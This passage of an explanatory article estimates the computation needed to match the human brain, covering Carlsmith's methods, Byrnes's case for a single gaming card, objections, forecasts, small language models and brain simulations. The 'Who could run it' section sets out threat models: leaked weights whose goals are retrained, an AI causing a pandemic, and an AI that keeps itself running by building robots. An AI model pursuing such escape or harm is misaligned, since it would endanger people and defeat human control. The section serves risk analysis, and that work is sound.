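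Carlsmith also uses EfficientNet-B2 to estimate the computation needed to match the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. For his middle estimate, he assumes that a program that matched people at recognising objects would need 100 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2, or 10^12 FLOP/s. He also assumes that the task uses 1% of the visual cortex, which has perhaps 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons. The task would then use 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain, so matching the whole brain would take 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Other assumptions give estimates from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

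He describes these inputs as "very made-up". The visual cortex handles movement, prediction and learning as well as recognition, and its cells can't be neatly sorted by task, so there may be no meaningful way to say what share of it an image classifier replaces.

### The energy limit

The limit method uses physics to look for a ceiling. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information always produces heat. Before a computer erases a bit, the bit can be 0 or 1, and afterwards it can only be 0. The computer now has fewer possible states, so its entropy has fallen. Total entropy can't fall, so the computer must pass at least as much entropy to its surroundings, as heat. The minimum energy per erased bit is

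E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the minimum is 3 × 10^−21 joules. The brain uses about 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

Converting this into FLOP/s requires assuming how many bits each FLOP erases. At one bit per FLOP, the ceiling is 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. An ordinary 8-bit operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one and so erases at least eight bits, which lowers the ceiling to about 10^21. Existing digital multiplier designs erase around 500 bits per operation, which would lower it to 10^19.

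Landauer's principle limits only the erasure of bits. A computer can in theory do any calculation while erasing almost nothing, as long as it keeps enough information to run each step backwards. If the brain worked this way, matching it could take more FLOP/s than the number of bits it erases per second.

The brain seems very unlikely to run near the minimum energy set by Landauer's principle, because its parts use far more. A single spike in the cortex uses 10 to 100 billion times kT. Even one molecule of ATP, which fuels cells, releases about 25 kT, and the brain's power supply allows at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful computation as one FLOP. If he is right, 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s would be enough. This argument depends on how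 efficient biology is and hardly at all on Landauer's principle.

### Comparing communication

The fourth method estimates the brain's computation from how much information it moves. Christiano roughly estimated that the brain sends 10^9 bytes a second over long distances and 10^11 between nearby neurons. Nvidia's V100, a leading AI chip when Carlsmith was writing, can exchange 3 × 10^11 bytes a second with other chips and 10^12 with its own memory. If the brain has the same ratio of computation to communication as the V100, it shouldn't perform more than the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s.

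Including memory changes the comparison greatly. If each synapse stores about one byte, matching the brain's memory would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

*A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015) applies a standard test of communication in supercomputers to the brain. The test measures how many links a computer follows per second as it searches a large network of points, in traversed edges per second (TEPS). Grace, who works at the research group AI Impacts, treated neurons as points, synapses as links, and a spike crossing a synapse as one traversal. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second per neuron, the brain performs between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. Sequoia, the best supercomputer of the time, reached 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, so the brain was somewhere between slightly slower and nearly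 30 times as fast.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* converts an estimate of the brain's communication, measured in traversed edges per second (TEPS), into FLOP/s. Eight supercomputers performed a fairly steady 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS. At that ratio, the brain's communication would correspond to 9 × 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

Both versions assume that evolution balanced computation and communication the way engineers do, but engineers keep changing that balance. In Nvidia's chips, arithmetic speed has grown much faster than memory bandwidth, so a conversion based on newer chips would give a higher FLOP/s estimate for the same brain.

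### Carlsmith's conclusion and later estimates

| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Counting spikes | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Retina, from Moravec's estimate | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Retina, from neural-network models | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Energy limit | At most 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication, compared with a V100 | At most 10^14 |
| Communication, from TEPS | 9 × 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^17 |

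Carlsmith gives most weight to estimates based on counting spikes. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is necessary at under 10%. These are the personal judgements of someone trained as a philosopher, and he warns that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low figures.

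Later writers have mostly reused Carlsmith's numbers. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts 10^15 FLOP/s as its benchmark for a human mind. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 and allows for a tenfold error either way, but describes the figure as a convenient unit rather than a claim that such a computer would reproduce a mind. Byrnes, who raised the memory objection to the 286, has argued for a lower figure than Carlsmith's. Simulating the brain's biology in detail is a different goal and could take up to 10^30 FLOP/s, according to a 2008 survey cited in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025).

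Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain. His range from counting spikes begins 100 times lower, and he thinks the true minimum could be lower still. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a sceptical forecast, mistakenly treats 10^15 as the lowest possible answer when it describes his result as a range from 10^15 to 10^21 FLOP/s.

### Could the figure be far too low?

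The most serious challenge to Carlsmith's central figure comes from the last row of the table of neuron models. David Beniaguev and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate a very detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. They needed a seven-layer network, which takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to run. Running one for each of the brain's 10^11 neurons would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, two million times that figure.

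The difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which make the neuron's response to incoming signals much more complicated. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulation, a small network with one hidden layer was enough.

Carlsmith doubts that the brain's abilities depend on all this complexity. The network had to predict the neuron's voltage and the timing of its spikes to the millisecond, which may be more precision than the brain uses. It can also take a powerful computer to predict something that computes very little, as when a supercomputer forecasts a hurricane.

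The researchers expected that a smaller network would be enough, and later work supports this. In 2023, Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same simulated neuron with a model that has fewer than 10,000 adjustable parameters. At two FLOP per parameter every millisecond, 10^11 such models would need roughly 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is a thousandth of the earlier figure but still 20 times the top of Carlsmith's main range.

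His range also depends heavily on counting spikes instead of time steps. If a program had to update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrived, even one FLOP per update would require 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. Some parts of the brain need even finer timing, such as the owl's hearing system, which detects differences of less than ten microseconds. Average firing rates could also be closer to 10 per second than 1, although Lennie's energy calculation makes this unlikely.

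### Could it be far too high?

The same method would overestimate the computation a chip performs. A V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles a second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that replacing it would take 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip performs 10^14, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Most transistors do a tiny part of each operation, and the same may be true of neurons.

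Neurons are unreliable, and the brain seems to compensate by using many of them to represent the same thing. Consistent with this, one study of recordings from living brains found that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons mostly varies in about ten independent ways. A computer has reliable parts, so it might need to track only those ten variables.

Evolution also worked under constraints that engineers don't face. The brain has to fit inside a skull, grow from a single cell and run on very little energy, and evolution could not start over with a new design. But some of the brain's methods may be hard to improve on. Christiano expected that for at least some tasks the brain is close to the best possible efficiency and uses most of its resources.

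Leaving out parts of the brain would save less computation than it might seem. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, contains about 80% of the brain's neurons but uses less than 10% of its energy. A few people born without a cerebellum have only mild impairments, though skilled movements such as surgery probably depend on it.

Carlsmith finds the reasons for lower figures stronger. This is reasonable when estimating how much computation would be enough, since a high estimate only shows that one particular way of copying the brain takes a lot of computation. But the transistor example doesn't show how much lower the figure should be, and a model that leaves out something essential would fail at any speed.

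### One chip at 10^15 FLOP/s

An H100's 16-bit peak is almost exactly 10^15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough, because measurements suggest that a synapse stores only about five bits. At 8 bits the H100 is twice as fast, and Nvidia's newer GB300 reaches about 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Hardware that matches his central figure is therefore cheap, but the cost rises steeply if that figure is too low. The table shows what other amounts of computation would cost if H100s cost $2 an hour and run at their full 16-bit speed.

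| FLOP/s needed | H100s | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.01 | $0.02 |
| 10^15 | 1 | $2 |
| 10^17 | 100 | $200 |
| 10^21 | 1 million | $2 million |

AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) estimated when hardware matching the brain would cost the same as a human worker, which it put at about $100 an hour. A 2020 update gave a 30% chance that this had already happened and a 45% chance that it would happen by 2040. At $2 an hour each, $100 an hour now rents 50 H100s, which together perform about 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s. That is near the middle, on a logarithmic scale, of the range that AI Impacts derived from TEPS.

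Supercomputers had passed 10^15 FLOP/s by 2008, and in 2020 Japan's Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, could perform 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This hardware alone did not produce human-level AI, because nobody had a program that could use it to match human abilities.

Modern AI programs are created by training, which requires suitable data and far more computation than running them. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP per image but took 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. At the same ratio, an AI that uses 10^15 FLOP per second of work would take 10^24 FLOP to train, or more than 30 years on one H100. The ratio varies widely between systems, but a chip that can run a model in real time may be far too slow to train it.

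The FLOP/s estimates also assume the hardware has enough memory and bandwidth. Storing one byte for each of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would take 100 to 1,000 terabytes, which would fill at least 1,250 H100s, although researchers disagree about whether an AI would need nearly that much storage. Reading one byte for each spike through a synapse would take 10 to 1,000 TB/s, the bandwidth of about 3 to 300 H100s. A program that worked like the brain would therefore reach the chip's memory limits well before its arithmetic limit, as language models do when generating text for a single user.

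### Evidence from large language models

Language models can now do many tasks that only people could do in 2020, so those tasks allow a second comparison between brains and AI. Carlsmith's examples of what a brain can do include reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour. GPT-5's token counts on METR's software tasks roughly indicate how much computation such work needs.

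OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's size. A model with 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V3, performs about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token. For a task that takes a person an hour, producing GPT-5's 100,000 to 1 million tokens in the same time would take

7.4 × 10^10 × (10^5 to 10^6) / 3,600 = 2 × 10^12 to 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s

A model with ten times as many active parameters would need up to 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s. These figures leave out the computation needed to relate each token to earlier ones, which can be substantial in long tasks. Even so, 10^15 FLOP/s appears to be more than enough for the tasks GPT-5 completes. This calculation also avoids the weakest step of the functional method, which is guessing what share of the brain the task uses.

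Early functional estimates may also have been too low, given how much computation large models use. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler compared several AI systems with parts of the brain and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic capacity. One system was Google's translation program, which had reportedly come close to human quality. Drexler assumed that the program needed 10^11 FLOP/s to translate one sentence a second and that translation takes 1% of the brain, which gives 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. A language model of DeepSeek-V3's size needs 2.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s to write one 30-token sentence a second. Using that figure instead raises Drexler's estimate to about 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, still below 10^15. The new estimate is probably too high, because it counts all the model's computation as translation when the model can do much more.

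No AI model can yet do everything the brain does, so models provide evidence about the computation needed for only some of the brain's abilities. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, did far worse than a person on Aggarwal and Welleck's visual games when the games ran at normal speed. Large models therefore support the lower half of Carlsmith's range only for work done in text. For fast perception and movement, the evidence still comes mainly from the brain.

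## Would one consumer graphics card be enough?

Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is about the peak speed of one H100, a chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might learn the way the brain does, thinks a gaming PC would probably be enough. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he gave a 75% chance that one PC with an RTX 4090, Nvidia's top gaming card in early 2023, could run human-level AI at human speed. He gave an 85% chance that a high-end gaming PC sold in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or more.

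Both probabilities assume that someone has already discovered the right algorithm. Byrnes asks what hardware the algorithm would need about three years after it became widely known, once programmers had made it efficient. He counts an AI as "human-level" only if it can match the mathematician John von Neumann at inventing science and technology.

### From synapses to a gaming PC

Byrnes treats the brain's own computation as an upper limit. He starts from Carlsmith's count of spikes through synapses but lowers the upper end from 10^15 to 10^14 per second, mainly because he thinks the brain has closer to 10^14 synapses than 10^15. He also allows only one FLOP per spike, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, citing a model of cortical neurons in which synapses perform simple AND and OR operations that would each take much less than one FLOP. This gives at most 10^14 FLOP/s, which is close to the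 RTX 4090's 8.3 × 10^13.

Byrnes expects the real requirement to be much lower. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few clock cycles, but it would take orders of magnitude longer to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Simulating neurons to run the brain's algorithm is similarly wasteful, so he would cut the figure by perhaps another factor of 100, to about 10^12 FLOP/s. He admits he offers no justification for that number.

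In December 2025 he added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo ran at about 3 MHz, and one programmer struggled to make an exact imitation run in real time on a 3 GHz PC. In the 1990s, less exact programs had played the same games on 25 MHz PCs, which had less than a hundredth of that clock speed. The example makes a large saving in computing power plausible, but we can't use it to estimate the saving for a brain.

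Memory looks like a bigger obstacle. The card has 24 GB, and one byte for each of 10^14 synapses would take 100,000 GB. Byrnes argues that a brain stores far less information than its number of synapses suggests. He assumes that about 10% of the cortex mainly holds information also found in a language model, such as vocabulary and celebrity gossip. He guesses that GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, would fit into 100 GB and contain 100 times as much of this knowledge as any person. On these assumptions, a tenth of the cortex would hold 1 GB and all of it would hold 10 GB. As a check, a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also accumulate about 10 GB.

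Ten gigabytes is just under 100 billion bits, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes has two explanations for such a low figure. Synapses calculate as well as store information, so a fact used in 1,000 calculations may need 1,000 synapses. The visual cortex also has to learn skills such as edge detection separately for each small part of the visual field, while a program can store each skill once.

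The RTX 4090 reads about 1,000 GB a second, so it could read all 10 GB about 100 times a second. Byrnes doubts that thinking requires even that much reading. People often fail to make a connection until somebody jogs their memory, which suggests that most of what they know is inactive at any moment.

In June 2024 Byrnes published two corrections. He raised his limit from 10 GB to 100 GB after a commenter, Gunnar Zarncke, reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books nearly word for word, including telephone directories, which are hard to compress. He also acknowledged that a learning system needs much more capacity than its final knowledge takes up, because it has to keep track of many hypotheses that turn out to be false.

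Byrnes left his probabilities unchanged, saying he had already allowed for errors of this size. But 100 GB doesn't fit on a 24 GB card. The PC would have to keep most of it in ordinary memory, which is much slower, so the claim now depends more heavily on most knowledge being inactive. The second correction matters too, because Byrnes believes that a real AGI must keep learning while it runs. He thinks the extra hypotheses are involved in fewer than 1% of spikes through synapses, and that the rest of the time the AI could use a compact version of its main beliefs.

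### Sparse circuits on dense chips

The most detailed objections concern how graphics cards calculate. Jacob Cannell, who has written about the hardware needs of brain-like AI, read a draft of Byrnes's post and argued that knowledge stored compactly takes more computation to use. Byrnes lowered his probabilities slightly in response. A long comment under the post develops the same argument with numbers.

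The comment accepts the figure of 10^14 spikes through synapses per second but points out that each neuron connects to only a few of the others around it. A graphics card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies full grids of numbers, so a program would have to fill in the missing connections with zeros. That turns 10^14 synapses into at least 10^15. Updating them 100 times a second takes 10^17 FLOP/s, about 1,200 times what an RTX 4090 performs.

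Running one mind also means processing a single stream, so memory bandwidth would limit its speed, as it does for a language model with one user. At one byte per operation, 10^14 operations a second require 10^14 bytes a second, the combined bandwidth of 100 RTX 4090s. Those cards would hold only 2.4 TB in total, and storing one byte for every synapse would take more than 4,000 cards.

Byrnes's low estimate of stored information doesn't resolve this, according to the comment, because efficient circuits are never compact. A neural network can store a three-dimensional scene in very little space, but it has to use all its parameters to compute a single point. A lookup table or a tree of subdivisions takes much more memory but finds the point in a few steps. If the brain is like the lookup table, compressing it to 10 GB would save memory but greatly increase the computation.

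Another commenter, hold_my_fish, thought the memory estimate was circular because it depends on the assumption that a 2022 language model already has all the capacity that human-level language needs, which is the hardest part of the question.

A computer engineer who works on inference chips estimated that the brain would need 6.8 × 10^16 operations a second, assuming 68 billion neurons, 1,000 connections each and 1,000 updates a second. The engineer thought that about 48 data-centre chips could do the arithmetic, but they would hold only about 5% of the 68 TB of weights. Holding them all would take 960 chips, at a total cost of perhaps $50 million. Davidad, an AI safety researcher, argued on X for 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, which again gives 10^17 FLOP/s for 10^14 synapses.

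### Byrnes's replies

Byrnes argues that a program doesn't need a counterpart for every neuron and synapse. The brain may represent an idea with a random set of active neurons, but a program could use a serial number instead. Neurons in the cortex form columns of about 100, and a programmer who knew what a column does might replace it with one short routine. He adds that existing models handle language, speech and images with 100 to 100,000 times less memory than 68 TB. The engineer agreed that an AI probably wouldn't need all 68 TB but still thought one RTX 4090 was too small.

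Byrnes compares the brain with GPT-3 to test whether the brain's bulky storage saves computation. If the cortex performs 10^14 FLOP/s and a tenth of it does the kind of work GPT-3 does, then a thought lasting 0.3 seconds takes 3 × 10^12 FLOP. He estimates that one forward and one backward pass through GPT-3, which he treats as roughly one thought, take 3 × 10^11 FLOP. GPT-3 would then be ten times as efficient as the brain, but Cannell's argument implies that it should be less efficient.

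His figure for GPT-3 is too low. At 2 FLOP per parameter, the forward pass alone takes 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP, and according to a reply in the comments, the two passes together take about 8 × 10^11. The reply also suggests that the brain might perform only 10^13 FLOP/s, which would put the brain ahead. With inputs this rough, the comparison is close to a tie. It provides no evidence that the brain gets far more thinking out of each operation, but it doesn't rule out a moderate advantage.

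The bandwidth objection is harder to dismiss. It applies to any program that requires the chip to read its weights about as often as spikes cross synapses in the brain. Byrnes answers that the right program would be organised differently. He may be right, but nobody has written that program, so we can't measure how much memory it would read.

### The forecasters' median

The forecasting site Metaculus has collected estimates since Aguirre (2019) asked *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?* The question concerns a machine that emulates a whole brain, passes a strong Turing test or otherwise reaches human parity by 2075, at a speed comparable to human thought. When Byrnes wrote his post, the median of 108 forecasters was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, more than 3,000 times his ceiling. The question is now titled *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability turn out to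 be?* In November 2025, the median of 126 forecasters was 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s | RTX 4090s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, with his hundredfold saving | 10^12 | 0.01 |
| Byrnes's ceiling | 10^14 | 1.2 |
| Reading one byte per spike | – | 100 |
| The engineer's count, arithmetic only | 6.8 × 10^16 | 820 |
| Sparse connections filled in with zeros | 10^17 | 1,200 |
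| Metaculus median | 1.6 × 10^17 | 1,900 |
| Storing one byte per synapse | – | 4,200 |

The forecast is spread widely around its median, with the middle half running from 3.5 × 10^14 to 5.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, a factor of about 150,000. A quarter of the probability lies below 3.5 × 10^14, so the forecasters consider Byrnes's ceiling unlikely but plausible.

Byrnes found only one specific argument for such high numbers in the question's comments, from Aguirre, who would be surprised if evolution had not come within a few orders of magnitude of Landauer's limit. Byrnes replies that a neuron spends much of its energy moving a spike along a fibre, which involves no computation. He also suspects that many forecasters imagine a much larger version of current language models, which might pass the Metaculus test by brute force. The forecast deserves little weight in any case, because the question may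 not resolve until 2075 and nobody has yet learned from being wrong about it.

### What fits on one card in 2026

Language models offer a partial test, since many now run on a single gaming card. Epoch AI compared them with the best models of any size in August 2025. These are scores on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science:

| Date | Single-card model | Score | Best model by then | Score |
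|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Mistral 7B | 18% | Claude 2 | 35% |
| June 2024 | Gemma 2 27B | 36% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54% |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 58% | o1 | 75% |
| July 2025 | EXAONE 4.0 32B | 74% | Grok 4 | 87% |

Epoch AI concluded that a model running on one RTX 5090 could match frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that developers often tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be longer.

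The newest single-card models can also work as agents. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model designed for a card with 24 GB of memory. According to *Agents Leave the Cloud*, Meta reported a score of 76.0% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. OpenAI had reported 74.9% for GPT-5 a year earlier, so Glimmer was about a year behind on this test. Artificial Analysis gave Glimmer a less favourable score for realistic office work.

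These results support Byrnes's view that a lot of ability fits into little memory. In May 2025 a model with 8 billion parameters scored 61% on the science test, twice the score of the original GPT-4, which Epoch AI lists at 1.8 trillion parameters. Some of that gain came from letting the small model reason at length before it answered. Small models often learn from the outputs of large ones, as Glimmer did, so their progress doesn't show that anyone could develop such models on small hardware.

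Working memory is a weak point because a transformer's KV cache can fill whatever space the weights leave. Byrnes had expected short-term information to take up little room compared with knowledge. The weights of Qwen 3.8 27B, another recent single-card model, take up about 17 GB at 4 bits. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* found that even with a compressed cache, an RTX 4090 had room for only about 112,000 tokens of context, less than half of what the model supports. The faster inference engines had room for fewer than 40,000 on an RTX 5090. An agent that works for days would need a better way to remember what it has done.

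A demonstration from December 2026 bears on the bandwidth objection. Axel Labs' *Unmodified 748B DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one RTX 4090* (2026) describes a model with 748 billion parameters and 510 GB of weights running at about 79 tokens a second on a machine with one active RTX 4090. Reading every weight for every token would take 40 TB/s, 40 times the card's bandwidth, so the model must leave most of its weights unread at each step, much as Byrnes imagines for human memory. Ordinary chips can therefore use a large store sparsely, at least when the program reads it in large blocks. The brain's connections are sparse at the level of single synapses, which is much harder for a graphics card to handle.

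Unlike a gaming PC, however, the machine has a server processor and used 468 GiB of ordinary memory. The desktop that Tom's Hardware used for its tests has 64 GB. The price of memory may matter as much as the card. With enough memory, one card can run models much closer to the frontier, since the best Chinese open-weight models of any size trail frontier American models by about four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US offerings*.

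If a lag of about a year continued, a single card would match the first human-level AI well within the three years that Byrnes allows. The trend may not continue, because a card with 24 or 32 GB may have too little memory for some abilities, however well developers compress the models. Byrnes bases little of his case on language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that they will never become AGI and that a different, more brain-like kind of algorithm will. His estimate is for that algorithm and has not been tested.

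### Who could run it

Byrnes picked the RTX 4090 because many private individuals own one. Nvidia had reportedly sold 130,000 by early 2023. If one such card can run human-level AI, he thinks only totalitarian surveillance could keep the technology under control, and limits on large data centres would do little once a trained model had leaked.

Those limits might not work at the objectors' figure either. At 450 watts each, 1,200 cards draw 540 kilowatts, which is too much for a house but far less than the data centres that train frontier models use. At the rental prices used earlier, 10^17 FLOP/s costs about $200 an hour. Regulators would have to monitor thousands of medium-sized clusters, which is difficult but much easier than monitoring every gaming PC.

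One commenter objected that control over *training* matters more, since a model must be trained before anyone can run it. Byrnes answers that weights leak sooner or later, and that changing a leaked model's goals takes far less computation than training a new one. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that one gaming card would be enough for training too, and that tens of thousands of groups could do it. He reasons that a person becomes a competent engineer after about 20 years of running one brain.

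He also expects such training to take only a couple of weeks. Fitting 20 years into two weeks means running at about 520 times human speed. If running at human speed takes a whole card, as in his upper estimate, the training would need hundreds of cards. Even with his hundredfold saving, it would need about six.

Large companies would still have smarter AI than a hobbyist, since they could run bigger systems. Byrnes doubts that this would protect anyone. He thinks an AI as inventive as von Neumann could probably cause a pandemic even if stronger systems existed elsewhere. He also notes that governments already fail to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous.

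The hardware requirement also affects whether AI could survive without people. A common argument is that an AI would not wipe out humanity, because nobody would be left to run the power grid and the chip factories. Byrnes imagines a single AI server with a solar panel and one remote-controlled robot, which builds a second robot from salvaged car parts, and so on. A few solar panels and a battery could power one card. He agrees that this scenario would not work if each robot needed 10,000 high-end chips to control it in real time.

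Finally, the requirement determines how many AIs could run once someone found the algorithm. Some people, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, have argued that developing AGI sooner is safer because less hardware would be available to run it. Byrnes thinks it is too late for that argument, since he expects there to be enough chips for hundreds of millions of human-level AIs. At his upper limit of 10^14 FLOP/s each, 200 million AIs would need 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, or 20 million H100s at full speed. If each AI needed 10^17 FLOP/s, the same chips could run only 200,000. In that case, waiting would make a bigger practical difference, because the world's stock of AI chips is still growing fast.

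## Brain simulations and their distance from real time

Carlsmith, Byrnes and the Metaculus forecasters all had to guess how much computation could replace the brain's neurons. A more direct approach is to simulate the neurons and time the program. Neuroscientists report the result as a real-time factor, the computing time divided by the time simulated. A factor of 1 means the simulation runs as fast as living tissue, and a factor of 100 means it takes 100 seconds to compute one second of activity.

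### Levels of detail

The computation a brain simulation needs depends on how much of each neuron's biology it includes. *Fast simulations of highly-connected spiking cortical models using GPUs* (2020) describes the leaky integrate-and-fire model as one of the simplest options. This model treats a neuron as a single point with one voltage, which drifts back to a resting level between incoming spikes.

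More detailed electrical models divide a neuron's branches into many compartments and calculate the current flowing between them, because a signal at the tip of a branch has a different effect from one near the cell's centre. Chemical models also track the molecules inside the cell.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap for copying a brain into software, estimated the computation a human brain would need in real time at each level. They also projected the earliest year in which $1 million would buy it, using separate trends for supercomputers and ordinary computers. AI Impacts lists their figures:

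| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Year, supercomputer trend | Year, ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical activity in compartments | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Metabolism | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |

The first figure is ten times the top of Carlsmith's main range. The 2019 date was too early, because 1,000 H100s, which together reach 10^18 FLOP/s at 16 bits, still cost tens of millions of dollars.

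The fastest machine in the November 2026 ranking by TOP500 (2026) is LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer that reached 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s on the standard test. In theory, that is twice the speed needed to run a spiking model of the brain in real time. The electrical model would need a machine about 4,500 times faster than LineShine, and the chemical model would need one 4.5 million times faster.

### One square millimetre of cortex

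The usual speed test is a model by Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann of the tissue under one square millimetre of cortex. It has about 77,000 point neurons and 300 million synapses, and it advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. *Constructive community race* (2025) describes how research groups competed to run it faster and with less energy. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, set the latest record and collected earlier results:

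| Year | Hardware | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, a brain-inspired machine | 20 |
| 2018 | 12 servers with Intel processors | 2.46 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, with new software | 1.00 |
| 2022 | 2 servers with AMD processors | 0.53 |
| 2023 | One RTX 4090 gaming card | 0.27 |
| 2023 | 35 boards with reprogrammable chips | 0.05 |
| 2026 | 4 Graphcore AI chips | 0.044 |

The Graphcore chips ran 22.7 times faster than real time, so they could simulate a day of activity in about an hour. Each chip has 1,472 cores, each with its own SRAM.

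Byrnes estimates that one RTX 4090 is probably enough for human-level AI. In the brain simulation, that card runs 300 million synapses 3.7 times as fast as real time. At that rate, simulating 100 trillion synapses in real time would take about 90,000 cards, even if sending spikes between cards took no time. Byrnes expects the right program to do without simulated neurons, so this doesn't refute his estimate, but that program would have to be tens of thousands of times more efficient than this simulation.

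### Four microseconds per step

At 0.1 milliseconds per step, one second of brain activity takes 10,000 steps, which the computer must process in order. Schöfmann and colleagues' system completes each step in 4.4 microseconds. In that time, the cores update their neurons, collect the new spikes, exchange them, and add each spike's effect to the neurons it reaches. Some spikes take effect in the very next step, so no core can safely run ahead of the others.

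Each step requires little arithmetic. On average, about 25 neurons fire, and their spikes reach about 96,000 synapses. At its peak speed, an H100 could do one addition per synapse, for all of these synapses, in a total of a tenth of a nanosecond. Delivering the spikes takes the largest share of the time because the program has to look up synapses scattered through memory. Updating the neurons takes the smallest share.

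Uneven work causes further delay because the other threads have to wait for the busiest one. Schöfmann and colleagues estimate that the system's 35,328 threads handle an average of 2.7 active synapses each per step, while the busiest handles about 18.

Adding chips can slow a simulation down. The simulation ran at 22.7 times real time on four chips but only 15.6 times on eight. Language models also slow down when chips spend more time synchronizing than they save on reading weights.

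Short steps therefore limit the speed of any such simulation. Neuroscientists would like to run the model 100 times faster than real time, which would leave one microsecond per step. A single hop across LineShine's network takes 1.07 microseconds, so a simulation that exchanged spikes over that network at every step would miss the target even if its calculations took no time. Steps of one millisecond would allow ten times the speed but would make spike timing less accurate. Where the biology permits, it is better to divide the model so that only slow neural connections run between processors, which can then compute several steps between exchanges.

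### Brain-inspired machines

Neuromorphic computers have hardware designed around spikes. SpiNNaker, developed at the University of Manchester, connects many low-power processors through a network modelled on the branching of nerve fibres. In *Real-time million-synapse simulation of rat barrel cortex*, Sharp, Petersen and Furber (2014) used prototypes with a thousand processors to simulate 50,000 neurons and 50 million synapses from the system that processes signals from a rodent's whiskers.

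SpiNNaker's designers planned for time steps of one millisecond. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, SpiNNaker first ran the cortex model 20 times slower than real time. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) describes how it later reached real time, which required dividing up the work on synapses to suit this particular model.

Other neuromorphic machines give up more flexibility. BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg University, uses analog circuits whose voltages behave like those of neurons but change about 1,000 times faster. Each chip has 131,072 synapses, so the cortex model would need more than 2,000 chips. Intel's Loihi and IBM's TrueNorth restrict the precision of synapse strengths and the kinds of neuron a researcher can simulate.

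In 2023 Western Sydney University announced DeepSouth, a computer designed to perform 228 trillion synaptic operations a second. That is close to the middle of Carlsmith's range for spikes through synapses in a human brain. This design capacity does not give a real-time factor, however, which has to be measured by timing a particular network.

Brains are still far more efficient than any of these machines. The four Graphcore chips use 13 billionths of a joule each time a spike reaches a synapse, compared with about 600 billionths for SpiNNaker in 2019. If a human brain has 10^14 such events a second, simulating it at the Graphcore chips' efficiency would take 1.3 megawatts, whereas the brain itself runs on 20 watts.

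### From mouse cortex to human scale

Larger simulations have usually run much slower than real time. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists several earlier ones, two of which appear below with newer results:

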